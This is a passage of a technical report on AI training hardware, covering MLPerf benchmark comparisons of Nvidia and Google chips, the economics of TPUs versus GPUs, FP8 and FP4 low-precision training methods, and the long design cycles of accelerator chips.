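On the DeepSeek-V3 task, 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs took 4.14 minutes and 1,024 GB300s took 8.03 minutes, 1.94 times as long. The comparison is fair in most respects because one company ran both tests in the same round on the same number of GPUs, although the number formats may differ.

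Even the best of these gains is smaller than the rise in peak performance. According to Nvidia's January 2026 specifications, Vera Rubin's peak for FP4 training is 35 petaFLOPS, 2.3 times the GB300's, and its memory bandwidth is about 2.75 times the GB300's. Software for a new chip usually improves, and Nvidia has already reported faster times on three tasks with a later version, though MLCommons has not verified them. The reinforcement learning gain may also be low because part of each step goes to running the code that the model writes, which a faster GPU doesn't speed up.

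About 80% of the closed-division entries in v6.1 ran on Nvidia hardware. The round was probably larger than v6.0, because Nvidia cites entry numbers as high as 138, while ServerNews counted 95 systems from 24 organisations in v6.0.

### Ironwood's results

Google published ten results in v6.1, some on Ironwood and some on Nvidia's GPUs. IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* (2026) reports that 8,192 Ironwood chips trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in about 102 seconds.

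That is far less than Vera Rubin's 4.14 minutes, but Google used eight times as many chips. Dividing by the number of chips doesn't make the comparison fair either, because the benefit of adding chips falls as a cluster grows. Vera Rubin kept about 97% of its efficiency going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs. By contrast, the GB300 took 8.03 minutes on 1,024 GPUs in v6.1 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192 in v6.0, so eight times the hardware was only about four times as fast. With more chips, each gets fewer tokens per step, and it becomes harder to overlap communication with computation.

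The closest match for Ironwood's result is that earlier one on 8,192 GB300s, which the cloud company CoreWeave submitted. It took 121 seconds, so Ironwood needed about 16% less time with the same number of chips on the same task. But Google had five more months to prepare, and the GB300 can use FP4, which Ironwood can't. The chips' peak FP8 speeds are similar, at 5 petaFLOPS for the GB300 and 4.6 for Ironwood, so a close result is plausible. This comparison doesn't establish that either chip is better. In v6.1 itself, Nvidia had the fastest time on this task with 10,240 GB300s, a quarter more chips than Google used.

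There is no good match for reinforcement learning. 东方财富网's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026) reports that 640 Ironwood chips finished the Qwen task in 18.02 minutes. Google ran generation and learning at the same time, and its training chips spent less than 3% of the time waiting, which is an achievement for reinforcement learning. Nvidia's result was 10.44 minutes on 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs. The two results are within 8% of each other in total chip time, but the larger cluster probably lost more time to communication, so a test at equal size would likely favour Vera Rubin by more.

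### Minutes against months

At its FP8 peak, Google's 8,192-chip machine could have done at most 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP in 102 seconds. DeepSeek trained the real model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. The benchmark therefore covers at most about 0.1% of the run.

A buyer can learn little about reliability from such a short test. The Gemini 2.5 run had several hardware failures an hour, but even at three an hour, fewer than one test in ten would include a failure. Silent data corruption is much rarer and would almost never appear. The timing also leaves out starting the system and compiling the program, up to a limit. Nvidia makes the same point about its own machines in *NVIDIA Blackwell Tops MLPerf Training 6.0 Across Every AI Benchmark* (2026), stressing that real runs last weeks or months and depend on uptime and quick recovery.

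Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test, though on a small model. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, they repeated on TPUs a full pre-training run that the Allen Institute for AI had done on GPUs. The institute had published its data, code and logs, so they could check their model against the original throughout. Their model matched the original on text that neither had trained on, and utilisation reached 57.4%. The run used around 6 trillion tokens and about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, some 65 times the most computation that Ironwood could have done in the MLPerf test. This is good evidence that a training recipe can move from GPUs to TPUs without harming the model, but the paper doesn't compare the cost.

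Most specialised training chips have no benchmark results to compare, so buyers have only the makers' own figures. Amazon, Cerebras, Huawei and Tesla were not among the 24 organisations in v6.0, and neither Nvidia's nor Google's account of v6.1 mentions them. Google has not published a result for TPU 8t either. A company with a fast chip might still stay out, since tuning a benchmark entry takes engineers away from other work, and Amazon already has a very large customer.

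### The case for each approach

Jouppi and colleagues argue for the TPU on the grounds that its stable design lets Google have tuned models ready when a new chip arrives. Working within one company also helps, because the chip designers can see what the model teams are planning, and the model teams can choose dimensions that fit the chip. On TPU v4, the speedup of Google's own applications almost matched the increase in peak performance, which supports the claim.

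It holds less well for anyone outside Google. Only Nvidia's platform had results for DeepSeek-V3 in June 2026, when the task was new, and Google's results followed in November. SemiAnalysis reported in September that Google's software for running PyTorch directly on TPUs was still in private testing. Google also now has more versions to tune for. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) counts four new TPU systems in a single year, and they don't all use the same network or helper processor.

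Nvidia's case for its GPUs rests on the range of tasks they can run, their software and their sales volume. In November 2025, Nvidia cited its results on every MLPerf task as proof that its GPUs are programmable and CUDA is mature. Four of the seven tasks have changed since then, with mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning replacing computer vision and graph networks, and the GB300 has run both sets. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, adds that 20 organisations submitted results on Nvidia hardware, including the University of Florida. A researcher who learns CUDA can work at any of them, and improvements by one user often reach the others. High sales also help Nvidia pay for a new generation every year.

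The argument from breadth is weak for large developers because they don't need a chip that handles many kinds of work. A company spending billions of dollars on language models gains nothing from a chip's speed at recommendations, and it can hire engineers to tune a less familiar chip. Small developers and researchers trying unusual models have much more reason to value CUDA.

Anthropic committed to over a million TPUs and, according to SemiAnalysis, uses them mainly for training. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) lists OpenAI, Meta and Oracle as other TPU customers. These choices suggest that large buyers find the TPU good enough, but they may also want more chips than Nvidia can supply or a better bargaining position. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, which may have influenced Anthropic's choice.

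### Who gets the saving

No independent test has compared the cost of a long training run on TPUs and GPUs. The nearest evidence is an inference test in which SemiAnalysis served the same Qwen model in FP8 on the Ironwood TPU and on the Blackwell B200 and B300 GPUs. It found that Ironwood gave up to 50% better performance per dollar. 卜 reports the costs per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second per user, in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地，Ironwood每美元性能最高领先B200 50%*: 18.1 cents on Ironwood, 22.2 on the B200 and 27.6 on the B300.

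Most of the advantage came from price. At 20 tokens per second per user, an Ironwood chip produced only 5% more tokens than a B200 but 50% more per dollar, so an hour on the B200 cost about 43% more. Nvidia has kept roughly 70 to 75% of its revenue after production costs in recent years. A company that designs its own chips avoids paying that margin, even if its chip is no more efficient than a GPU.

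The results also depended on the setup. 卜 notes that Nvidia's chips kept the advantage when they used FP4. A GB300 rack that ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs was about 30% better per dollar at moderate response times, although Ironwood did not yet have the same optimisation. Chen and colleagues' Trainium3 results were similarly mixed.

The price advantage should carry over to training, since a buyer pays for the same chips, but the size of the saving might differ because the cost of a training run also includes communication across thousands of chips, failures and the engineers who keep it going. If moving to a cheaper chip delays a model by a month, the cost of leaving a large cluster idle could cancel much of the saving. Google and Amazon can spread the work of switching over many models and years, and they keep the margin that would otherwise go to Nvidia. Outside developers get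 only the share of that margin that Google and Amazon choose to pass on.

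## Training in eight and four bits

Nvidia, Google and Amazon quote the highest speeds of their newest chips in FP4, and without FP4 a TPU 8t is only 1.37 times as fast as an Ironwood. Developers can use those speeds for training only if a model trained with 4-bit numbers is about as good as one trained with 16-bit numbers. Experiments since 2024 have largely established that FP8 training meets this standard. The FP4 results are also good, but they come from smaller runs, and nearly all are from Nvidia.

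### Why fewer bits are faster

To multiply two numbers, a chip multiplies every bit of one fraction by every bit of the other and adds up the results. Counting the leading 1 that floating-point formats don't store, the fraction has 8 bits in BF16, 4 in the most common kind of FP8, and 2 in FP4. A multiplication therefore takes 64 one-bit products in BF16, 16 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. The rest of the circuit shrinks much less, because the chip still adds the results of separate multiplications together at high precision. Halving the length of each number also lets the same wires and registers carry twice as many numbers.

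Halving the number of bits usually lets a chip do about twice as much arithmetic in the same area. Nvidia's study *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that FP4 matrix arithmetic runs four times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300. But the gain depends on the chip's design; Trainium3, for example, runs FP4 no faster than FP8.

Halving the bits also halves the memory traffic for every weight and activation the chip reads. The memory needed for training falls much less, because Nvidia kept everything except the working copy of the weights in FP32. Shrinking that copy from 16 bits to 4 saves about 1.4 of the 18 bytes used per parameter.

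The drawback of FP4 is its narrow range. It has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Its largest value is 12 times its smallest non-zero one, compared with about 230,000 times for the common kind of FP8. Gradients vary far more than that, and many are below 10^-12. If gradients were stored directly in FP4, any with a magnitude under 0.25 would round to zero and any much above 6 would overflow.

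### One block, one scale factor

The remedy is block scaling, the microscaling that Trainium3 has circuits for. The software usually sets a block's shared scale factor to its largest absolute value divided by 6. It divides each number by the factor and rounds the result to FP4, and the chip multiplies the factor back in later. Here is a block of eight numbers whose largest is 3, so the scale factor is 0.5:

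| Original | Divided by 0.5 | Nearest FP4 value | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 6.00 | 6 | 3.00 | 0 |
| −1.30 | −2.60 | −3 | −1.50 | −0.20 |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 2 | 1.00 | +0.10 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| −0.35 | −0.70 | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| −0.02 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 | +0.02 |

Any number smaller than 1/24 of the block's largest becomes zero, so one outlier can make the rest of the block very inaccurate. If the first number were 12, the scale factor would be 2, four of the other seven numbers would become zero, and the remaining three would become 1 or −1. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* points out that such errors accumulate, because rounding happens again in every layer and at every step.

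Smaller blocks and finer scale factors reduce the rounding error. In MXFP4, an industry standard, 32 numbers share a scale factor that must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each factor in FP8, with a further FP32 factor for the whole matrix. If the largest number in the example were 3.1, the ideal factor would be 0.52. MXFP4 would have to round this up to 1, leaving the values 4 and 6 unused and rounding 0.20 to zero as well. NVFP4 can get much closer to 0.52, but it uses 4.5 bits per number once its scale factors are included, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

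Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in each of two four-bit formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4. The final loss was about 1.5% higher than BF16's with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4, which needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. Two chips with the same peak FP4 speed can therefore differ considerably in how useful that speed is for training, depending on which format they support. However, a better training method may make up for a weaker format. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) describes how the model's developers closed the gap with BF16.

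### DeepSeek-V3 and FP8

Before DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, no large open model had used FP8 for training, according to DeepSeek's retrospective, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Nvidia's H100 had supported the format since 2022. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that earlier methods weren't stable enough to save money, and cites the trouble DeepSeek went to as confirmation.

DeepSeek ran most of its matrix multiplications in FP8. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists the embeddings, output layer, expert router, normalisation and attention as the parts kept in higher precision. Most of these add little arithmetic, so the higher precision slows training only slightly.

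DeepSeek used one scaling factor for every 128 neighbouring activations and one for every 128 × 128 block of weights. Earlier methods had shared a factor across at least a whole row. Finer scaling reduced the range of values each group had to cover, so DeepSeek could use the more precise FP8 format in the backward pass too, where others had used a format with more exponent bits and fewer fraction bits.

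Another problem was that the matrix units in H100-generation GPUs keep only about 14 bits when they add up FP8 products, and the rounding errors grow with the length of the sum. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes moving each partial sum to the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units after every 128 products and continuing the addition there in FP32.

The survey *DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the loss in FP8 training stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16 training. DeepSeek measured this on two test models, of about 16 and 230 billion parameters, not on the full model. The full model was still competitive with the best of its time, and by September 2025 Nvidia was describing FP8 training as widely adopted.

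### What it takes to train in four bits

For its main NVFP4 experiment, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 loss for most of the run. The gap then widened to slightly over 1.5% as the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, fell towards the end. Benchmark scores were close. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did slightly better at mathematics and about three points worse at coding, which Nvidia suspects was noise.

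Plain rounding to FP4 made Nvidia's models diverge, meaning that the loss rose and did not recover. The team combined four remedies:

- It kept about 16% of the weight matrices in BF16, most of them near the end of the network. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, protecting the last four blocks was enough to keep training stable, while protecting the first four was not.
- It applied a random Hadamard transform, which mixes each group of 16 numbers so that no outlier stands alone. A single 12 among fifteen zeros becomes sixteen numbers that are each 3 or −3. Both inputs to a multiplication get the same mixing, which then cancels out of the result. Nvidia used this only when calculating weight gradients, because elsewhere it made the small model worse.
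- It rounded gradients at random, in proportion to distance. In the worked example, 0.10 becomes 0.2 after scaling and always rounds to zero. Stochastic rounding sends it up to 0.5 in 40% of cases, so the average is right. Doing the same to weights or activations made training diverge.
- It gave each 16 × 16 square of weights one scale factor. The backward pass reads the matrix by columns instead of rows, so blocks cut from rows would round the same weight differently in the two passes.

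When Nvidia dropped these remedies one at a time, starting 3.4 trillion tokens into the 12-billion-parameter run, the loss got worse each time. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) puts numbers on a similar test, though with models of at most 7 billion parameters and an extra correction for channels with unusually large values:

| Recipe | Loss gap to BF16 |
|---|---|
| All remedies | 0.59% |
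| Without stochastic rounding | 0.66% |
| Without the Hadamard transform | 0.73% |
| Without square blocks for weights | 0.75% |
| Without stochastic rounding or the Hadamard transform | 0.85% |
| Without higher precision in the last four layers | 0.91% |

The protected layers matter most, which is unfortunate, since they are also the remedy that gives up the most speed.

Small tests like this one can mislead. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared recipes on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. They found that weaker recipes often looked better at first, and that the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Their best recipe finished a trillion tokens with gaps to BF16 of just under 1.2% and 0.81%. A close variant of that recipe had worked with every layer in FP4 on small models in short runs, but when they put every layer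 of the 8-billion-parameter model in FP4, it diverged after 300 billion tokens.

### Larger runs in 2026

Nvidia has since pre-trained two released models in NVFP4. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, trained on 25 trillion tokens. By the end of the run, 7% of its parameters had gradients of exactly zero. Nvidia found that NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 on a smaller model, because it rounded tiny gradients to zero. It's unclear how much harm this did. When the engineers switched a copy of Super to an 8-bit format at 19 trillion tokens, the loss improved but the benchmark scores did not, so they finished the model in NVFP4.

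The larger model, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters, uses 55 billion of them for each token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as DeepSeek-V3 and a fifteenth of the 10^26 FLOP in earlier examples. At three points in training, Nvidia switched a copy of the model to BF16, trained it for another 74 billion tokens and compared its loss with the original run's. The gap averaged less than 0.4%. This is a reasonable substitute for training a second model entirely in BF16, which Nvidia did not do, but it would miss any damage that a short stretch of BF16 can't undo.

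Ultra diverged twice. The first time, at about 8 trillion tokens, the cause was BF16 rather than FP4. To reduce communication, the engineers had started summing the output layer's gradients in BF16, which has too few fraction bits to register the small contributions from parts of the model that predict tokens further ahead. Going back to FP32 fixed the problem.

Nvidia never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. A copy of the model that was switched to BF16 also diverged, which is evidence against 4-bit arithmetic as the immediate cause. But that copy had already trained on 16 trillion tokens in NVFP4, so the test can't rule out damage from the earlier 4-bit training. Nvidia went back to the 15-trillion-token point, began lowering the learning rate early and cut the run short at 20 trillion.

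Ultra was the largest stable NVFP4 run that Nvidia knew of. There is no public record of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google pre-training a frontier model in FP4, but they may have done so, since they seldom publish their number formats.

*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) notes that two well-known "4-bit" models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, store their experts in four bits but keep attention and other sensitive parts in higher precision. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains how DeepSeek prepared its model for four-bit experts. During post-training, the software rounds the expert weights to FP4 and then converts them back to FP8 before multiplying. The model learns to tolerate the rounding, but the training arithmetic gets no faster.

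DeepSeek uses real FP4 weights when the model generates attempts for reinforcement learning. Generation has no backward pass, so there are no gradients to lose to rounding. Memory bandwidth usually limits decoding speed, so smaller weights make it faster. Reinforcement learning may well benefit from FP4 sooner than pre-training does.

### Do fewer bits act like fewer parameters?

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, predicted that narrow formats would soon stop paying off. They trained 465 small models at 3 to 16 bits and found that lowering the precision raised the loss much as removing parameters would. With weights, activations and attention all at P bits, a model of N parameters behaves like one with

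effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. They assumed that the cost of training is proportional to parameters × tokens × bits. Fewer bits then pay for more parameters, but each parameter counts for less. They found the best trade at 7 to 8 bits, and warned that going below 4 would require models more than four times as large.

A γ of about 4 reproduces both conclusions. The table below compares it with a γ of 2.1, for which 4 bits is the best trade-off. The "value" columns show effective parameters for the same compute, scaled so that 16 bits equals 1.

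| Bits | Effective share, γ = 4 | Value, γ = 4 | Effective share, γ = 2.1 | Value, γ = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.4 | 93% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.1 | 62% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.5 | 23% | 1.9 |

Later results fit the second pair of columns better. *QuEST* (2025) fitted a similar law with a better rounding method and found that 4 bits was slightly better than 3 and better than every higher precision. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model is further evidence. At γ = 4, moving from 8 bits to 4 should have reduced its ability to that of a model with under 5 billion parameters, which would normally score clearly lower on benchmarks. Its scores were not clearly lower, although Nvidia, unlike Kumar and colleagues, had protected the most sensitive layers.

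The general idea has held up, but the 7-to-8-bit optimum hasn't. γ seems to reflect the training method more than a general law. The original fit came from models of 30 to 220 million parameters that used integer formats and rounded only in the forward pass. Kumar and colleagues called their trends "suggestive rather than prescriptive".

### How many doublings are left

Lowering precision can probably double training speed only once more, in the step from FP8 to FP4, and developers will get only part of that gain. On a chip that doubles its speed each time the number of bits is halved, work that takes 100 hours in FP8 would take 72.5 hours if 15% of the matrix arithmetic had to stay in BF16. The FP4 part would take 42.5 hours and the BF16 part 30, for a speedup of 1.38 times. If that 15% could run in FP8, the speedup would be 1.74 times.

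Matrix multiplication took between about half and 70% of the running time in the models Nvidia measured, so making it 1.38 times faster speeds up the whole run by a factor of only 1.16 to 1.24. Attention is especially hard to speed up. Hu (2026) found in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* that Blackwell's FP4 units don't automatically make it faster, because converting the softmax results becomes the bottleneck.

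The loss gap also cancels some of the gain. In Nvidia's comparison of formats, closing a gap of one percentage point took 36% more tokens. At that rate, closing Ultra's gap of up to 0.4% would take roughly 13% more tokens, which would cancel most of the gain in the slower case. This is a crude conversion from a much smaller model, and it may be too pessimistic, since benchmark scores barely moved. The gain would also be larger on a chip like the GB300, which runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8, so the extra tokens would cancel a smaller share of it.

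Going below four bits looks unpromising. The multiplier is already tiny, and shrinking it further would not shrink the circuits that add up its results. With NVFP4's scale factors, going from 4-bit to 2-bit numbers would cut storage by less than half, from 4.5 bits per number to 2.5. Even at γ = 2.1, two bits give no better value than eight. QuEST did train stably with 1-bit weights and activations, so a better method could change this, but none of the chips described so far multiplies faster below four bits.

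Nvidia's hardware can also skip some of the arithmetic. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) combines FP4 on Vera Rubin with 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four numbers are zero and the chip skips them. So far that work covers finished models, not pre-training.

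## Designing chips before the models exist

Nvidia announced the GB200, its first system with FP4 arithmetic, in March 2024, but did not publish a long FP4 pre-training run until September 2025. Its engineers had therefore built the FP4 circuits without knowing whether developers could use them for pre-training. FP4 was a fairly safe choice because it also speeds up inference. Other design choices are riskier, and every chip team has to make them years before the models exist.

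### From forecast to deployment

Jouppi and colleagues give two to three years for an accelerator, and that time covers eight stages. Companies rarely publish how long each stage takes, so the months below are a rough schedule for a large chip that takes 32 months in total.

| Stage | What happens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Workload forecast | Designers estimate which models customers will run and how large they will be | 0–3 |
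| Architecture | They choose the arithmetic units, memory and links, and simulate models on them | 3–8 |
| Logic design | Engineers describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog | 8–15 |
| Verification | They simulate the circuits to find errors, and prove some parts correct | 9–18 |
| Physical layout | Engineers and software position the circuits and the wires between them | 12–18 |
| Tape-out | The company sends the finished layout to the foundry | 18 |
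| First silicon | The foundry makes and packages the first chips (about five months), then engineers test them | 18–26 |
| Deployment | The foundry makes the chip in volume and technicians install it | 26–32 |

Engineers can correct an error by editing a file before tape-out, but afterwards they need new masks, which carry the patterns the foundry prints on the wafer, and they may wait months for the corrected chip. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group covering all kinds of chips, only 14% of projects had a design that worked the first time.

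*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) also puts the development of a new chip at two to three years and $30–80 million. A large training chip on a recent process costs far more to develop.

Google released five generations of Gemini between December 2023 and November 2025, about one every six months. At that rate, four to six generations come out while one chip is being designed, though successive models often share much of their architecture.

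Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, date three of Google's tape-outs, which can be compared with the dates when Google announced the chips:

| | Tape-out | Public announcement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | August 2023 | 36 months |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | December 2023 | 27 months |
| Trillium | October 2022 | May 2024 | 19 months |

Google sent the TPU v5p design to the foundry 14 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It later used the chip to train Gemini 2.5, which it released in March 2025, three and a half years after the design went to the foundry. Given these gaps, the whole cycle probably took more than three years, unless Google was using the chips internally well before it announced them.

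A TPU stays in use for about six years, so the forecast made at the start of its design has to be roughly right for eight or nine years.

### What TPU v2's designers bet on

TPU v2 took about two and a half years to develop, from late 2014 to May 2017. When Google announced the first TPU in 2016, the company's main workload was the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers that it used mostly for recommendations and advertising.

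Jouppi and colleagues credit the TPU's long life to six early decisions. In order of importance, these are systolic arrays, number formats with a wide range, HBM, dedicated links between chips, SRAM that the program controls, and vector units. All six rest on broad assumptions rather than on a particular kind of network. The designers expected networks to spend most of their arithmetic on matrix multiplication, tolerate imprecise numbers, need a lot of memory bandwidth and outgrow a single chip. They already had evidence for the bandwidth assumption, because ordinary memory had been the bottleneck in TPU v1. HBM gave TPU v2 about 30 times the bandwidth.

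Google made a narrower bet with the SparseCore, which it built for the embeddings in recommendation models. Those models fell from 61% of the workload in 2016 to about 25% in 2022, but Google could move the SparseCore to other work because it was programmable.

| Year | Google's TPU workload |
|---|---|
| 2016 | MLPs 61% |
| 2019 | Transformers 21%, in a fairly even mix of network types |
| 2022 | Transformers 60%, recommendation models about 25% |
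| 2026 | Transformers 74%, recurrent networks under 0.5% |

The 2016 figure is for TPU v1, which only did inference, while the 2026 figures are for training TPUs, so some of the change may reflect what Google used each machine for.

Google researchers posted the Transformer paper in June 2017, a month after TPU v2 entered service, and presented it at a conference that December. Jouppi and colleagues count 15 months from the conference to the 21% share. That was too little time to design and deploy a chip for Transformers, but Google didn't need one because a Transformer consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which TPU v2 already did well.

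### The hardware lottery

Hooker's essay on the "hardware lottery" suggests a less flattering explanation for the TPU's long life. In this lottery, a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better.

Unsuitable hardware held back neural networks for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were too slow at matrix multiplication to train deep networks. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

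Hooker argues that specialised chips make unusual ideas even more expensive to try. For example, Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported in 2019 that capsule networks, which use small groups of neurons to represent an object's parts and their arrangement, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. Chipmakers have little reason to support such ideas, since a chip pays for itself only if its intended use lasts more than about three years, and matrix multiplication is the safest operation to design for.

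The Transformer's history supports part of this argument. Its inventors wanted a model that could do more work in parallel than a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and can't start a step until the previous one finishes. For a batch of 64 sequences of 512 tokens, a recurrent network multiplies its weights by 64 tokens at a time, 512 times in a row, while a Transformer can multiply them by all 32,768 tokens at once.

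By the roofline rule, TPU v2 must process about 66 tokens per load of the weights to keep its multipliers busy, and the recurrent network nearly reaches that number. Ironwood needs about 316, so the same network would leave its multipliers idle about 80% of the time unless the network's weights fitted in SRAM. As chips gained arithmetic faster than memory bandwidth, they became less suited to the older kind of model.

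Matrix multiplication stayed dominant partly because researchers looked for models that relied on it. The TPU's survival is weaker evidence of good forecasting than it first appears, because the chips themselves affected which models were practical.

But hardware wasn't the only reason Transformers won. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, compared them with recurrent networks of the same size, regardless of speed. The recurrent networks predicted early tokens in a text about as well as Transformers did, but predicted later ones less well. A model that makes better use of a long text would have that advantage on any chip. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

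*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that Transformers may now be crowding out text diffusion, in which a model refines many tokens together instead of writing them one by one. This is a poor example of the hardware lottery, because most text diffusion models are themselves Transformers. They also suit current accelerators, since they do more arithmetic per load of the weights when generating text. If text diffusion remains rare, the reason is more likely to be the quality of its output, or the effort already invested in the usual method.

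### Models shaped to fit chips

Researchers sometimes say that they changed a model to suit the hardware. The first version of Mamba, a newer relative of the recurrent network, made little use of a GPU's matrix units. For Mamba-2, in 2024, Tri Dao and Albert Gu simplified how the model updates its memory so that they could rewrite most of the work as matrix multiplications. This made the core layer run two to eight times as fast. Each update lost some flexibility, but the extra speed let them use a larger memory. Nvidia has since used Mamba-2 layers in its Nemotron 3 models.

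Slow links between servers can also shape a model's design. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to experts on at most four servers because DeepSeek's GPUs had much less bandwidth between servers than within each server. Huawei's Pangu team also designed around its hardware, choosing dimensions for its largest model that divide evenly on Ascend chips.

Amazon's Ergo is a recent case. Xie and colleagues point to its activation function, the simple operation between two matrix multiplications in a feed-forward block, and say that it mostly benefits speed. The function sets negative numbers to zero and squares the rest. It needs one fewer weight matrix and one fewer multiplication than the function most open models use. It is also easy to merge into a neighbouring operation, and software can skip some of the work on the zeros.

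凤凰网 reports that Amazon designed Ergo together with Trainium3SR. But Ergo's activation function would save work on any accelerator, so it isn't evidence that Trainium in particular shaped the model. Xie and colleagues describe the rest of Ergo as very conservative, with no architectural innovations from after January 2025. A chip team would find such a model easy to forecast.

### Starting the next chip early

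A company that takes two to three years to develop a chip can still release one every year if it works on two or three at once. Google's tape-outs of TPU v5e, v5p and Trillium were 13 months apart. Nvidia used to introduce a new data-centre architecture about every two years. It now releases a new product every year, partly by following a new architecture with an improved version. The GB300 of 2025, for example, kept most of the GB200's design but had more memory and faster FP4 arithmetic.

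When chip design schedules overlap, each team must start before it knows how the previous chip performs in large training runs. Trillium taped out more than a year before Google announced TPU v5p, so lessons from customers' use of v5p came too late to influence its design.

Chipmakers can also respond sooner by making several versions of one generation. Google worked with different partners on TPU 8t and 8i, and Huawei paired the same 950 die with different memory. Amazon reused Trainium3 in Trainium3SR, which gives it a new product to offer before Trainium4 is ready.

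Companies can also buy parts of a design. *Amazon and Synopsys ink multi-year billion-dollar deal* (Martindale, 2026) reports an agreement intended to speed up Amazon's chip design. Synopsys licenses ready-made circuit blocks, such as those that connect a processor to memory or to other chips. A team that licenses a block doesn't have to design it from scratch, but still has to fit it into the layout and check that it works with everything else.

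Deployment depends on buildings as well as chips. According to 凤凰网, AWS used to take about 30 months from signing a lease to opening a data centre, as long as it takes to design a chip. It has cut this to about 12 months and aims to halve that. Factories now do about half of the electrical and mechanical work while builders prepare the site. AWS says it scaled up deployment of Trainium3 30% faster than that of Trainium2. This time is saved at the end of the cycle, so customers get the same chip sooner.

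### Blackwell's delay

Nvidia's schedule for its Blackwell chips slipped in 2024. In May, Nvidia expected to increase shipments in its third fiscal quarter, which began in late July. In early August, The Information reported a design flaw that would delay large shipments by at least three months. Nvidia confirmed later that month that it had changed a mask to improve yield, the share of working chips on each wafer. It moved the increase in production to its fourth quarter.

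Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the chip had worked but the flaw made the yield low, and that this was entirely Nvidia's fault. The company avoided a much longer delay because it could correct the existing design. An error in the architecture would have sent the engineers back to a stage before tape-out.

The delay hardly hurt Nvidia's business. Its data-centre revenue rose from $26.3 billion to $30.8 billion in the quarter when Blackwell production should have increased, because customers kept buying the older Hopper GPUs. It sold $11 billion of Blackwell products the following quarter. Developers could also continue training on Hopper, so it is hard to attribute a late or weaker model to the delay. The delay did more harm to a company that had prepared a building for Blackwell racks and couldn't fill it with anything else.

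Press reports also described overheating and leaks in the racks, problems that suppliers had largely fixed by May 2025. Huang said that a Blackwell system needed seven new types of chip, all entering production together. If each had a 90% chance of being on time, independently of the others, the chance of all seven being on time would be only 48%. A yearly schedule leaves little room for delays, since a three-month slip uses up a quarter of a product's time as the newest one.

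### AlphaChip and its critics

Google has used AI in physical chip layout since 2020, with a system now called AlphaChip. It decides where to put large blocks such as memories, a task called macro placement. The system positions the blocks one at a time on a grid, and a conventional program then places the smaller circuits around them. Each layout gets a score, a quick estimate based on wire length, wiring congestion and how tightly the circuits are packed. Reinforcement learning uses the score to improve the next attempt.

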